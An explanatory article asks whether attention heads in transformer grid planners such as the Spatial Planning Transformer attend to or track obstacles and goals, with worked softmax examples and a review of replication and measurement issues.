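# Do attention heads in transformer planners track obstacles and goals?

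## What is a transformer planner, and what does an attention map over a grid show?

A transformer planner is a neural network that receives a map and a goal and outputs a route, a set of moves, or the distance from every place on the map to the goal. It is built around a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation and that most language models now use. A transformer treats its input as a collection of items called tokens and repeatedly computes how much information each token should take from each of the others. When the tokens are the cells of a map, an attention map shows these amounts by shading the cells light or dark.

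Whether bright obstacles in an attention map show that the network takes account of obstacles depends on what the map's numbers are and what the network does with them afterwards. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and *Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers* (Chaplot, Pathak and Malik, 2021) printed maps from a planner, the Spatial Planning Transformer, in which the bright cells seemed to be obstacles or the goal.

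### The task

The simplest version uses a square grid. Each cell is free or blocked, one free cell is the goal, and an agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, never into a blocked cell. The action distance of a free cell is the smallest number of moves from it to the goal. Here is a 5 by 5 grid with five obstacles (#), a goal (G) and the action distance of every other cell:

```
12  11   #   1   G
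11  10   #   2   1
10   9   #   #   2
 9   8   #   4   3
 8   7   6   5   4
```

The second cell in the top row is three columns from the goal and would be three moves away on an empty grid. With the wall in between, it is eleven moves away, because the only way round runs along the bottom row. A planner that had only the goal's position would get this cell's distance badly wrong. Once the distances are right, repeatedly moving to the neighbour with the smallest distance gives a route to the goal.

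Chaplot and colleagues trained their network to output this kind of distance grid. Its input is two grids of zeros and ones, one marking the obstacles and the other the goal. The true distances came from Dijkstra's algorithm, a classical method that works outwards from the goal. Training on 100,000 maps reduced the squared error between the network's distances and the true ones.

Other planners are set up differently. *UPath* (Ananikian, Drozdov and Yakovlev, 2026) allows diagonal moves of length √2. Its network predicts, for each cell, the ratio of the distance on an empty grid to the true distance, and A*, a standard search algorithm, uses the prediction to decide where to search first. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a 30 by 30 maze and must return it with a shortest path marked. The best of the paper's small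 transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, gets 84.7% of mazes entirely right, compared with 8% for a control network without the repetition.

### From cells to tokens

The Spatial Planning Transformer first turns each cell's two numbers (blocked or not, goal or not) into a vector of 64 numbers. It applies the same small function to each cell, so every obstacle starts with the same vector, and so does every ordinary free cell. The network then lays the rows of the grid end to end, so a 15 by 15 map becomes a list of 225 tokens.

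A transformer has no built-in information about which tokens in that list are neighbors in the grid, so a second vector is added to each token to encode its position. Chaplot and colleagues compute this vector with sine and cosine waves from the token's number in the list. Two cells that touch vertically are then 15 places apart, and the network has to learn that 15 places means one row. The waves make this easier because a shift by any fixed number of places is a fixed linear operation on the position vector, which is why Vaswani and colleagues chose them.

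There are more direct ways to encode position. The maze model in *Planning with Transformers* (2026) sums learned vectors for the row, the column and the place in the list. *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) uses rotary embeddings, which leave the token vectors unchanged and bring in position only when the network compares two tokens.

A token can also represent more than one cell. In *UPath*, a convolutional network first condenses the 64 by 64 map into a feature map, and each position in that feature map becomes a token. A bright token in the attention map therefore stands for a region, and its vector already combines information from several cells.

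### One attention head

An attention head is a unit that lets each token take a weighted average of information from other tokens. Three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update one cell, the query cell, the head multiplies its query with the key of every cell on the map, which gives one score per cell. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. With the queries, keys and values of all cells stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

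```
softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V
```

where d_k is the length of a query or key vector. The division by √d_k keeps the scores in a sensible range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their product has variance d_k, and very large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a head gives a score of 2 to each of the five obstacles and 0 to the other 20 cells for the query cell in the top row discussed above. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 5 × 7.39 + 20 × 1, or about 56.9. Each obstacle receives 7.39 / 56.9, or about 13.0% of the attention, and every other cell receives about 1.8%. The obstacles make up 20% of the cells and receive about 65% of the attention.

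The query cell is token number 2, so these 25 weights form the second row of the head's attention matrix. Cut that row into five pieces of five, stack the pieces, and the attention map appears (in percent):

```
 1.8   1.8  13.0   1.8   1.8
 1.8   1.8  13.0   1.8   1.8
 1.8   1.8  13.0  13.0   1.8
 1.8   1.8  13.0   1.8   1.8
 1.8   1.8   1.8   1.8   1.8
```

The wall stands out clearly. The goal, in the top right corner, is as dim as any empty cell.

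Softmax gives every unmasked cell some weight, so a faint glow across the whole map means nothing. The weights are also shares of a fixed total, so they depend on the number of cells. If the same five obstacles were on a 15 by 15 grid, with the same scores, their share would fall from 65% to about 14%. A percentage of attention should therefore be reported with the percentage of cells it covers. Dividing the first by the second (65 by 20, or about 3.2) gives an enrichment ratio.

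### Many heads, several layers

A single head combines all the information it gathers into one average. Transformers therefore run several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that one can draw information from the goal while another draws it from nearby walls. The Spatial Planning Transformer has five layers with eight heads each.

The transformer adds each head's output to the token's own vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input and adds its output to it, and each head's contribution is a separate term in the sum. The Spatial Planning Transformer rescales the vector after each addition, so the result is not exactly a plain sum of these terms.

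A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads. It processes each token separately, using two linear maps with a step in between that sets negative numbers to zero. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the same division in language models, where feed-forward layers process information within a position and attention moves it between positions.

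In the Spatial Planning Transformer, attention is the only way a cell can receive information about another cell, because the encoder, the feed-forward layers and the final step that reads a distance off each token all handle cells one at a time. If the network correctly assigns the top-row cell a distance of eleven, and its distances stay correct as walls and goals move, some heads must have brought in information about the goal and the wall. This follows from the architecture alone, without an attention map. The architecture doesn't determine which heads did it, or whether the information came straight from the goal or in stages through cells in between. The same inference doesn't hold for *UPath*, because its convolutions also mix information between neighbouring cells.

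On a 15 by 15 grid, each head has 225 rows of weights, one for each query cell, and each row gives one attention map. Five layers of eight heads therefore produce 9,000 maps for a single problem. The maze network of Shen and colleagues has four layers of eight heads and 900 cells, so it produces 28,800 maps each time the block runs. The block can run 96 times on one maze.

Any published picture is therefore a selection or an average. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) presents heatmaps from a language model that solves grid problems written as text. The procedure averages over all heads, keeps only the attention from the last token, pools the tokens that spell out each cell and rescales the result. Averaging can hide a single head's preference. If one head in eight put 65% of its attention on the obstacles and the other seven spread theirs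 evenly, the average for our small grid would be about 26%, barely above the 20% expected with no preference.

### What the picture leaves open

Even when an attention map shows high attention on a wall, and this isn't due to chance or averaging, the map doesn't show what information the head copied from the wall or whether the plan depended on it.

The uncertainty about what the head copied comes from how a head is built. Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head takes information from is completely separable from what information it takes. The query and key weights form a scoring part, which produces the attention map. The value weights and the output weights, which write the result into the residual stream, form a value part, which the map does not show at all.

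In the bright wall example, the same attention map can deliver different information to the query cell, depending on what the value part copies. If the value part copies a 1 from every obstacle and a 0 from every other cell, the query cell receives 0.65, a number that rises with the count of obstacles but doesn't show where they are. If the value part copies each cell's row number, the query cell receives about 2.8, a rough average of the rows containing obstacles. If the value part writes zeros, the query cell receives no information.

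Even the words "from the wall" need care after the first layer, because each token then holds information that earlier heads have moved into it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an example in a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. A head attended strongly from the word "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into that "a", and the later head was responding to it. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In a planner, a free cell could likewise be bright in the fourth layer's attention map because earlier heads moved information about the goal into it.

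Finding out whether the plan depends on the attention takes an experiment. Shen and colleagues, who call attention weights "only a partial view of computation", tested a maze network that alternates between updates that read the maze in again and updates that do not. Without interference, the network solved 71.0% of test mazes. When they forced attention to be perfectly even during the updates that read the maze, it solved 0.1%. When they did the same to the other updates, except the last one in each cycle, which produces the answer, it still solved 67.3%, a drop too small to separate from chance variation between training runs. Both kinds of update have attention maps, but the maps don't show which updates the network could nearly do without.

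A head *attends* to obstacles, or to the goal, if it puts more attention weight there than some stated baseline predicts. It *tracks* the goal if its attention follows the goal from map to map and the information it carries about the goal affects the plan. On the small grid above, a head that always favours the top right corner would attend to the goal. But it wouldn't track the goal, because it would still favour that corner if the goal moved to the bottom left.

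*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines a network that can attend to 256 landmarks while heading for a goal. In two separately trained copies, attention was concentrated near the goal. The landmark nearest the goal, regardless of the starting position, received 2.52 and 1.85 times the attention expected by chance. The best landmark, which gives the shortest total path from the current position through the landmark to the goal, received 1.59 and 1.43 times chance. Paths through the most-attended landmark were 9.0 and 11.8 cells long, compared with 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for one picked at random. The extra attention to the best landmark is therefore not evidence that the network had worked out a route through it.

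## What did the Spatial Planning Transformer's attention maps appear to show?

Chaplot and colleagues drew attention maps of the Spatial Planning Transformer for two query cells and described them in one sentence. They reported that at least one of the eight heads attended to obstacles, one attended to the goal, and some attended to nearby obstacles "to get accurate planning distance". They put the maps and the description in Appendix D of the 2021 paper and never refer to that appendix in the main text. They base their argument for the network on how accurately it plans and on an idea about how distances could spread across a map.

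### Passing distances across the map

Earlier networks for this task passed information between neighbouring cells, and Chaplot and colleagues compared the Spatial Planning Transformer with two of them. A Value Iteration Network (VIN, 2016) updates every cell from a small window around it and repeats this many times. A Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN, 2018) uses a convolutional LSTM, which also controls how much of a cell's old state to keep. In both, information about the goal reaches distant cells only after many updates.

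In a transformer, a head can move information between any two cells in one step. Chaplot and colleagues thought this could help when two distant cells have no obstacle between them. The number of moves between them is then the number of rows plus columns that separate them, so the model could calculate one cell's distance to the goal by adding that number to the other cell's distance.

This would reduce the number of updates needed in the 5 by 5 grid from the previous section. The second cell in the top row is eleven moves from the goal, so the goal's influence needs eleven updates to arrive if each update reaches only the adjacent cells. The route has three straight stretches (four moves along the right-hand column, three along the bottom row and four along the second column), so three updates are enough if each can cover a whole stretch. At one update per layer, the Spatial Planning Transformer's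 five layers would allow for three updates but not eleven.

In a network that worked this way, the top-row cell would attend to the free cell at the foot of its own column, where the route turns. Attention to the goal fits the idea for cells with a clear run to it, and attention to obstacles might help to establish whether a run is clear. But the idea needs all other cells to attend to distant free cells, and the authors don't describe that pattern. The figure in the appendix therefore doesn't show the mechanism that motivated the design.

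Two convolutional layers with 1 by 1 kernels encode each cell separately before the attention layers, and a single linear layer after them turns each cell's final vector into a predicted action distance.

### Accuracy, and an attempt to repeat it

Each of the 100,000 training maps contained zero to five rectangular obstacles. Besides navigation, Chaplot and colleagues tested planning for a robot arm with two joints. For the arm, the axes of the grid are the two joint angles, and a blocked cell is a pair of angles at which the arm would hit something. The table gives the percentage of moves each network predicted correctly.

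| Setting | VIN | GPPN | Spatial Planning Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 15 by 15 | 86.2 | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| Navigation, 30 by 30 | 83.6 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Navigation, 50 by 50 | 80.8 | 92.0 | 99.4 |
| Robot arm, 18 by 18 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 99.2 |
| Robot arm, 36 by 36 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 99.8 |
| Unfamiliar maps, average | 60.6 | 87.0 | 95.2 |
| Map inferred from observations, average | 57.1 | 63.9 | 82.3 |

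The unfamiliar maps had 15 to 20 obstacles or came from scans of real buildings. In the last row, the network started without a map, and a second network had to produce one from the robot's observations.

Unlike the transformer, the two older networks get worse as the maps grow, as one would expect if being able to move information farther in one step helps. But this comparison doesn't test that directly, because the three networks also differ in other ways.

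An independent team's version of the network scored much lower. Chaplot and colleagues' project page doesn't link to any code. Ranjan, Bhakta and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers*, wrote the network from scratch after several failed attempts to reach Chaplot and colleagues. Their version scored 84.4% on 15 by 15 maps, where the original paper reports 99.1%, and 84.8% on 30 by 30 maps. They lacked the computing power to train on the largest maps.

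Ranjan and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from the accuracy measure and the size of the obstacles, neither of which the original paper specifies precisely. Their tuning results fit the first explanation. A better configuration cut the squared error in the predicted distances from 1.537 to 0.651, yet accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 85.1%. This could happen if, for example, the measure accepted only one of two equally short moves. Such a measure would also make their score hard to compare with the older networks' scores, which they took from the original paper.

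Ranjan and colleagues also varied the number of heads per layer. The network scored 84.65% with four heads, 84.40% with eight and 84.24% with sixteen. So the task doesn't require eight heads, and a job that one head does in one network could be split between two heads in another. We can learn little from these scores about how much any head matters in a trained network, because they trained each version separately and didn't remove heads after training.

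They did not examine any attention maps. No one appears to have repeated the inspection in Appendix D on any copy of the Spatial Planning Transformer, although Ranjan and colleagues published code that someone could use to train one.

### Two query cells and one sentence

A wall that is brighter than its surroundings is easy to see, so there is no reason to doubt that Chaplot and colleagues saw one, but it is hard to generalise from it. Their examples cover one layer's eight heads at two query cells, which gives 16 attention maps, while the network produces 9,000 for every 15 by 15 problem. Chaplot and colleagues don't report how many maps they looked at or how they picked the examples. Among so many maps, some would probably show bright obstacles even if no head consistently gave obstacles more attention.

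The paper doesn't name the layer either. This matters because, after the first layer, a head might attend to an obstacle's token to get information that heads in earlier layers moved there from other tokens.

The remark about nearby obstacles is the most specific of the three and the easiest to misinterpret. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the 5 by 5 window around the query cell, regardless of what the window contains. If a wall two cells thick runs through the window, 10 of its 25 cells are blocked, so 40% of the attention falls on obstacles. On a 15 by 15 map with 30 blocked cells, obstacles make up only 13% of the whole. The enrichment ratio is therefore 3, even though the head attends to those cells only because they are close. Chaplot and colleagues report no score and no baseline, so their description doesn't distinguish attention to obstacles from attention to nearby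 cells in general.

The phrase "to get accurate planning distance" describes a purpose, which the researchers inferred because attention weights don't show it directly. The inference is reasonable, since a wall beside a cell can force a detour and change the cell's distance. But the researchers didn't switch off any of these heads to see whether the distances became less accurate, or train a second copy of the network to see whether similar heads appeared again.

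In one trained network, at two query cells, some heads appeared to put extra weight on obstacles, on the goal or on nearby obstacles. This is reason enough to look for heads that attend to obstacles or the goal, but it doesn't show that any head tracks either of them.

Researchers have interpreted attention over robots' camera images similarly. *Learning Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion End-to-End with Cross-Modal Transformers* (2021) describes a walking robot whose attention goes mostly to nearby obstacles in front of it. On mountain terrain, the attention alternates between the ground at its feet and the distant goal, which the paper interprets as longer-term planning. *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (2026) averages attention over heads on two camera frames and interprets the bright areas as evidence that the network attends to doorways and to the boundaries between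 free space and obstacles.

Chaplot and colleagues give no figures for how much attention obstacles or goals receive relative to their share of the cells, or for how much the plan changes when the contents of those cells are replaced. *VLG-Drive* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, reports both measurements for a strip along the expected route. The strip's share of the attention was 6.74 times its share of the cells. Replacing the strip's contents moved the planned positions by 0.414 metres, compared with 0.043 metres for an equally large random set of cells.

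### TransPath and UPath

Later planners in this line of work have not filled the gap. *TransPath* (Kirilenko, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022) combined a transformer with a classical search on 64 by 64 maps. In one version the network predicts the same distance ratio as *UPath*, and in another it predicts how likely each cell is to lie on a shortest path. With the ratio, the search explored 37% as many cells as ordinary A* and found a shortest path in 85.4% of the test problems.

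The paper contains no attention maps and no analysis of single heads. Kirilenko and colleagues tested attention only by training a purely convolutional version without the transformer block and comparing it with the original. The test problems had obstacles that made the shortest path more than 1.5 times as long as it would be on an empty grid. Both versions predicted the likely path cells. The search found a shortest path in 85.2% of the problems with the transformer block and in 61.7% without it. Without the block, the predicted path also tended to break into fragments.

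So the block helps, probably by relating distant parts of the map. The test can't show which heads are responsible, or even whether attention alone is responsible, because the block also includes feed-forward layers. The convolutional version still succeeded more often than not, whereas a Spatial Planning Transformer without attention would have no way to move information from one cell to another.

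The difference is in the encoder. A convolution with a 3 by 3 kernel computes each output from a cell and its eight neighbours, and after two such convolutions the output depends on a 5 by 5 patch. *TransPath* applies such layers before attention to pick out local features such as obstacle corners and narrow passages. As in *UPath*, each token therefore describes a patch of the map, which may contain both wall and open floor. To test whether a head attends to obstacles, one must first decide what counts as an obstacle token. There may also be less need for heads that attend to nearby obstacles, since the encoder has already supplied that information.

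Even a complete account of attention in such a network would explain only part of how the final route comes about, because the route also depends on the search. In *Generative models for grid-based and image-based pathfinding*, Kirilenko, Andreychuk and colleagues (2025) replaced the search with repeated steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted path probability. This reached the goal in 87.8% of problems, and the routes were on average 43% longer than the shortest ones. With the search, they were about 0.25% longer.

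Ananikian and colleagues' *UPath* network keeps the same overall design, with three attention blocks. They trained it on random noise and simple shapes, then tested it on ten quite different kinds of map. Its best version led the search to a shortest path in 72.6% of problems. On the same maps, *TransPath* did so in 32.3% and made the search explore 11% more cells than ordinary A*. A network that does well on one family of maps can therefore do badly on another, so attention patterns seen on familiar maps may not persist on unfamiliar ones.

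Ananikian and colleagues also print no attention maps in *UPath*. They tested two other parts of the design: the rule that leaves obstacle and goal cells out of the training error, and a set of skip connections that carry the encoder's output directly to the decoder, the convolutional part that produces the final predictions. The search explored 45.3% as many cells as A* with the skip connections and 53.7% without them. Because these connections bypass the attention blocks, an obstacle can change the prediction even if no attention head passes on information about it.

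## Why might a head attend to obstacles, the goal or nearby cells?

All three patterns that Chaplot and colleagues described could arise in the first layer of the Spatial Planning Transformer without any planning. A head in that layer can use only each cell's type (free, blocked or goal) and its place in the list of tokens. That is enough to produce an attention map that highlights obstacles, the goal, or obstacles close to the query cell.

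The arguments for this are derived from the network's design. They establish what its heads could do, and in one case what they can't do. Chaplot and colleagues don't analyse the trained network's weights, so the arguments don't establish what its heads learned to do.

### Four terms in a first-layer score

Each token enters the first attention layer as the sum of a content vector x, which encodes the cell's type, and a position vector p. The network rescales its vectors only after attention, so the head reads x + p directly. If a single matrix A stands for the query weights, the key weights and the division by √d_k, the score that query cell i gives to cell j is

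```
(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ A (xⱼ + pⱼ)  =  xᵢᵀA xⱼ  +  xᵢᵀA pⱼ  +  pᵢᵀA xⱼ  +  pᵢᵀA pⱼ
```

| Term | Depends on | A pattern it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Content with content | the types of both cells | free cells attend to obstacles |
| Content with position | the query's type and the other cell's position | free cells attend to the top right corner, whatever is there |
| Position with content | the query's position and the other cell's type | cells on the left of the map attend to obstacles more than cells on the right |
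| Position with position | both positions | cells attend to their neighbours |

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) used this expansion to examine the language model BERT. The two mixed terms looked nearly uniform, plausibly because most words can appear anywhere in a sentence. They may matter little in the planner too, because its training maps place obstacles and goals at random. *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game* (Lin, Li and Yang, 2024) split the first-layer scores of a trained network in a similar way.

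For any one query cell, two of the four terms depend on the other cell's type and two on its position. The softmax exponentiates the sum of these terms, so each cell's weight before normalization is a factor for its type multiplied by a factor for its position.

A first-layer head can favour obstacles, or obstacles in certain places, but it can't pick out the ones that block the route. This is because the ratio between its attention weights on two cells depends only on the types and positions of those cells and of the query cell. Suppose one obstacle stands between the query cell and the goal and another stands off to the side. If the goal moves so that the second obstacle is in the way, the ratio between the weights on the two obstacles stays the same.

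The clean split between content and position depends on adding the position vector to the content vector. The maze network of Shen and colleagues instead uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key by angles that depend on their positions, so the effect of a match in content varies with the offset between the tokens. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues argue in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (2025) that this entangles what a token is with where it is. Such a network has no separate table of cell types to inspect.

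### A lookup of cell types

All obstacles share one content vector and all ordinary free cells another, while the goal, which is always on a free cell, has a third. The content-with-content term can therefore take only nine values, which fit in a 3 by 3 table. Here is a possible table for a head that attends to obstacles:

| Query cell | Score for a free cell | Score for an obstacle | Score for the goal |
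|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

On a 15 by 15 map with 30 blocked cells, a free query cell would put about half its attention on obstacles if the other three terms were zero. A head that attends to the goal would need a larger entry in the top right of the table, because only one of the 225 cells is the goal. A score of 5.4 would put about half the attention on that cell.

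Neither head needs any information about routes. Because the goal has its own content vector, a head that gives it a high score would attend to it wherever it is on each map. So even a goal pattern that appears on thousands of maps could result from a lookup.

To attend mostly to nearby obstacles, a head also needs a position factor that favours cells close to the query. Suppose obstacles get a score of 2 for their type, and all cells in the 5 by 5 window around the query get another 2 for their position. If 10 of the map's 30 obstacles are in the window, those 10 cells receive about 55% of the attention. The 15 free cells in the window receive 11%, the 20 distant obstacles 15%, and the remaining 180 cells 18%. The head favours nearby obstacles over nearby free cells, but it does so by multiplying two simple preferences, one for obstacles and one for nearby cells.

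### Close in the list or close on the map

The position factor has to come from the position vectors, which encode a cell's place in the flattened list. *TENER* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that the product of two such vectors depends only on how many places apart the tokens are, whichever comes first. The product tends to fall with distance, though not steadily.

In the Spatial Planning Transformer's encoding of a 15 by 15 map, the dot product of a cell's position vector with itself is 32. The product is 30.8 with the vector for the next cell in the list, and 17.6 with the vector for the cell seven columns away in the same row. It is 13.6 with the vector for the cell directly below, which is one move away but 15 places later in the list. The last cell of one row and the first cell of the next are on opposite sides of the map, but their product is 30.8 because they are consecutive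 in the list.

A head puts the matrix A between the two position vectors, so it doesn't use this plain product. Yan and colleagues found that the relation to distance disappeared when they used random matrices there. Training therefore has to produce locality, and it could do so in several ways. For example, A could shift the query by 15 places before the comparison, because a shift by a fixed number of places is a linear operation on the position vector. The head would then favour the cell directly below.

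The waves also contain some information about columns. One of the 32 frequencies on this map repeats every 14.6 places, almost exactly the length of a row, so cells in the same column have nearly the same value on that wave if they are only a few rows apart. A head that relied on it would attend to a vertical stripe. Adding a slower wave would reduce attention to distant rows, leaving a patch around the query cell.

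Row ends are still a problem for any attention score that depends only on the offset in the list. A head with such a score must treat the next token the same way everywhere, even at the end of a row, where that token is a cell on the far side of the map rather than the neighbour on the right. *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention* (2021) proves that, for a single frequency, the score depends only on the offset exactly when the combined query and key matrix is a rotation times a constant.

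This suggests a flattened-index test. Take the last cell of the seventh row on a 15 by 15 map as the query cell and compare the attention it gives to these cells:

| Cell | Places away in the list | Moves away on an empty map |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand neighbour | −1 | 1 |
| First cell of the eighth row | +1 | 15 |
| Cell directly above | −15 | 1 |
| First cell of the seventh row | −14 | 14 |
| Cell directly below | +15 | 1 |

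If the head attends to cells that are close in the list, the first cell of the eighth row should be about as bright as the left-hand neighbour, and the cells above and below should be dimmer. If it attends to cells that are close on the map, the cells above and below should be bright and the first cell of the eighth row dark. All five cells should be free, so that cell type doesn't affect the comparison. Chaplot and colleagues report no such test, so the obstacles they call nearby might be close in the list or on the map.

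The robot-arm maps differ because joint angles are circular, so the right edge of an 18 by 18 map adjoins the left edge. The last cell of a row is therefore next to the first, which is 17 places earlier in the list. For any other cell outside the top row, going back 17 places leads to the cell diagonally up and to the right, which is two moves away. A score based only on the offset can't distinguish these cases. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for networks that read successive states of a grid with joined edges, no such score can single out the right neighbourhood for every query cell.

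A network can escape this limit if its scores also depend on the query cell's position in the list. Kazemian and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on cellular automata, grids in which each cell's next state depends on the current states of its neighbours. The networks received each grid as a flattened list and had to learn a separate vector for each position. On a 6 by 6 grid with joined edges, they predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly under deterministic rules that were not in the training data. Blocking attention to the relevant neighbours reduced accuracy, while blocking attention to the same number of random cells had little effect. So a transformer can recover a grid's neighbourhoods from a flattened list, at least with learned position vectors.

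Encoding each cell's position with fixed waves over the flattened list may make it harder for a head to attend to nearby cells. In *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a 4 by 4 puzzle similar to Sudoku. Networks with waves based on the place in the list solved 78.1% of new puzzles on average, compared with 97.7% for separate row and column waves and 95.6% for learned vectors that started out small. All three solved nearly every training puzzle. The Spatial Planning Transformer's high reported accuracy on new maps suggests that its flattened encoding gives it enough information about rows and columns, but does not suggest that its first-layer attention is local on the map.

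A head that attends to nearby cells can also provide information about obstacles without attending to them more than to other cells. If a head attends only to the cell directly below the query cell and copies its content, the query cell receives the information needed to determine whether a move down is blocked. The head's attention pattern would be the same on every map, with or without a wall.

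### What a plan needs to know about the goal

On an empty map, a cell's distance to the goal is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Each token contains its own position from the start, but attention has to bring in the goal's position, which it can do without any head focusing on the goal.

A first-layer head that attends equally to every cell loses the goal's location. Because its value weights are linear, its output depends only on the average of x + p over all cells. The average position vector is the same on every map of a given size, and the average content vector depends only on how many cells are free and how many are blocked. Moving the goal to another free cell therefore doesn't change the head's output.

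In the second layer, uniform attention can carry it, because a feed-forward layer has by then had a chance to combine content with position. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each token contains its row and column numbers and a marker that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and ignore the network's rescaling of its vectors. The sinusoidal encoding contains rows and columns only indirectly, so a real network would need extra units to extract them. One feed-forward unit can then compute

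```
max(0, row + 15 × goal − 15)
```

On a 15 by 15 map, one unit equals the row number at the goal and zero everywhere else. A second unit does the same for the column. If the goal is in row 4 and column 12, the units average 4/225 and 12/225 over the 225 cells. A second-layer head that attends equally to all cells gives every cell both averages. The next feed-forward layer can multiply them by 225 to recover the goal's row and column, then add the differences from the cell's own row and column. For a cell in row 9 and column 3, this gives 5 + 9 = 14 moves.

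The feed-forward layer can calculate these absolute differences exactly, since |a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). This network would plan perfectly on empty maps even though all its attention maps would be uniform.

*Deep Sets* (2017) presents a design for networks whose output shouldn't depend on the order of their inputs. The network processes each item separately, adds up the results and then processes the sum. According to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), every function of a set whose members come from a countable collection can take this form. In principle, uniform attention could therefore carry the positions of obstacles as well as the goal. But the goal is one of at most 225 cells, while the obstacles can form an enormous number of layouts, and a token has only 64 numbers in which to store a summary. Selective attention therefore seems more useful for obstacles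 than for the goal.

A head's attention can also fall between uniform and sharply focused. If a first-layer head gives the goal a score of 2 and all other cells 0, the goal receives only 3.2% of the attention on a 15 by 15 map, but that is about seven times as much as any other cell. The average of the position vectors therefore shifts slightly towards the goal's, and later layers could amplify that shift. The network might therefore get all the information it needs about the goal's location from a head whose attention map barely shows the goal.

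A head sharply focused on the goal would deliver a stronger signal, and could do so in the first layer instead of the second. The network has only five layers in which to work out detours, so training might produce such a head because starting early helps. This is only a weak reason to expect goal heads in this network, because training doesn't always find the most efficient solution.

Kazemian and colleagues describe two versions of their network that do the same job with different attention arrangements. One has a separate first-layer head for each neighbour. The other has a single head that attends to all the neighbours at once, followed by a feed-forward layer that separates the information again. Both were almost perfectly accurate on deterministic rules, so the task alone doesn't determine what the attention maps look like.

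### The same picture in a later layer

The limit on first-layer heads doesn't apply from the second layer on, because a token is no longer just x + p and the score expands into many more terms. For example, first-layer heads could copy the goal's position into every obstacle's token. A second-layer head could then combine this with the obstacle's own position and give more attention to obstacles between the query cell and the goal.

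A bright obstacle in the second layer could therefore reflect either a lookup of the cell's type or the obstacle's relation to the goal. The head might also be collecting unrelated information stored in the obstacle's token. This is plausible because Chaplot and colleagues train the planner to output −1 at every obstacle, whatever the rest of the map looks like, so most of an obstacle token's 64 numbers aren't needed for its own output. The network could use them to store information for other cells, though nobody has shown that it does.

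The cellular-automaton networks show that such a picture can mislead. Their first layer gathers the states of a cell's neighbours. Their second layer finds earlier cells that had the same arrangement of neighbours and copies the states those cells took. Under a deterministic rule, the same arrangement always leads to the same state, so the brightest cells in a second-layer map should all be in one state, say "on". The head responds to what the first layer wrote into their tokens, so cells that are on because of a different arrangement should stay dim. A reader who looked only at the bright cells could wrongly conclude that the head attends to cells because they are on.

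Moving the goal would help separate these explanations in a planner. If the ratio between the head's attention weights on two obstacles changes, the head is using more than the cells' types and positions. If the ratio stays the same over many maps, a simple lookup is the better explanation, even in a later layer.

### Two heads with the same map

Suppose two heads both put 60% of their attention on the goal and spread the other 40% evenly over the remaining 224 cells. Their attention maps are identical for every query cell on every map. One head's value part copies the column number, and the other's copies the marker that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Here is what each would deliver on a 15 by 15 map as the goal moves:

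| Goal's column | Output of the head that copies columns | Output of the head that copies the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 0.6 |

The first output determines the goal's column exactly, since it rises by about 0.6 for each column the goal moves to the right. The second is always 0.6 because every map has one goal, so it indicates only that a goal exists.

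Both heads attend to the goal wherever it is on each map, but only the first, which copies the goal's column, could track it. Replacing the first head's output with a constant could ruin the plan, unless another head also carried the column. Replacing the second head's output with a constant 0.6 would leave every predicted distance unchanged.

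## How can a pattern seen in attention maps be measured?

The enrichment ratio measures how much a head favors one kind of cell, such as obstacles. It is the share of the head's attention that goes to those cells divided by their share of the map. A head with no preference scores 1, and the ratio for obstacles in the 5 by 5 example was about 3.2.

Ratios for different kinds of cell aren't comparable, because each kind has a different maximum. If obstacles cover 30% of a map, a head that gives them all its attention has a ratio of 3.3. For a single goal cell among 225, the maximum is 225. A head with 5% of its attention on the goal therefore has a ratio of about 11, even though 95% of its attention is elsewhere. The goal can also stand out in the attention map. If the colour scale runs from zero to the brightest cell and the other 95% is spread evenly, every other cell appears at about a twelfth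 of the goal's brightness. It is best to report the raw share next to the ratio.

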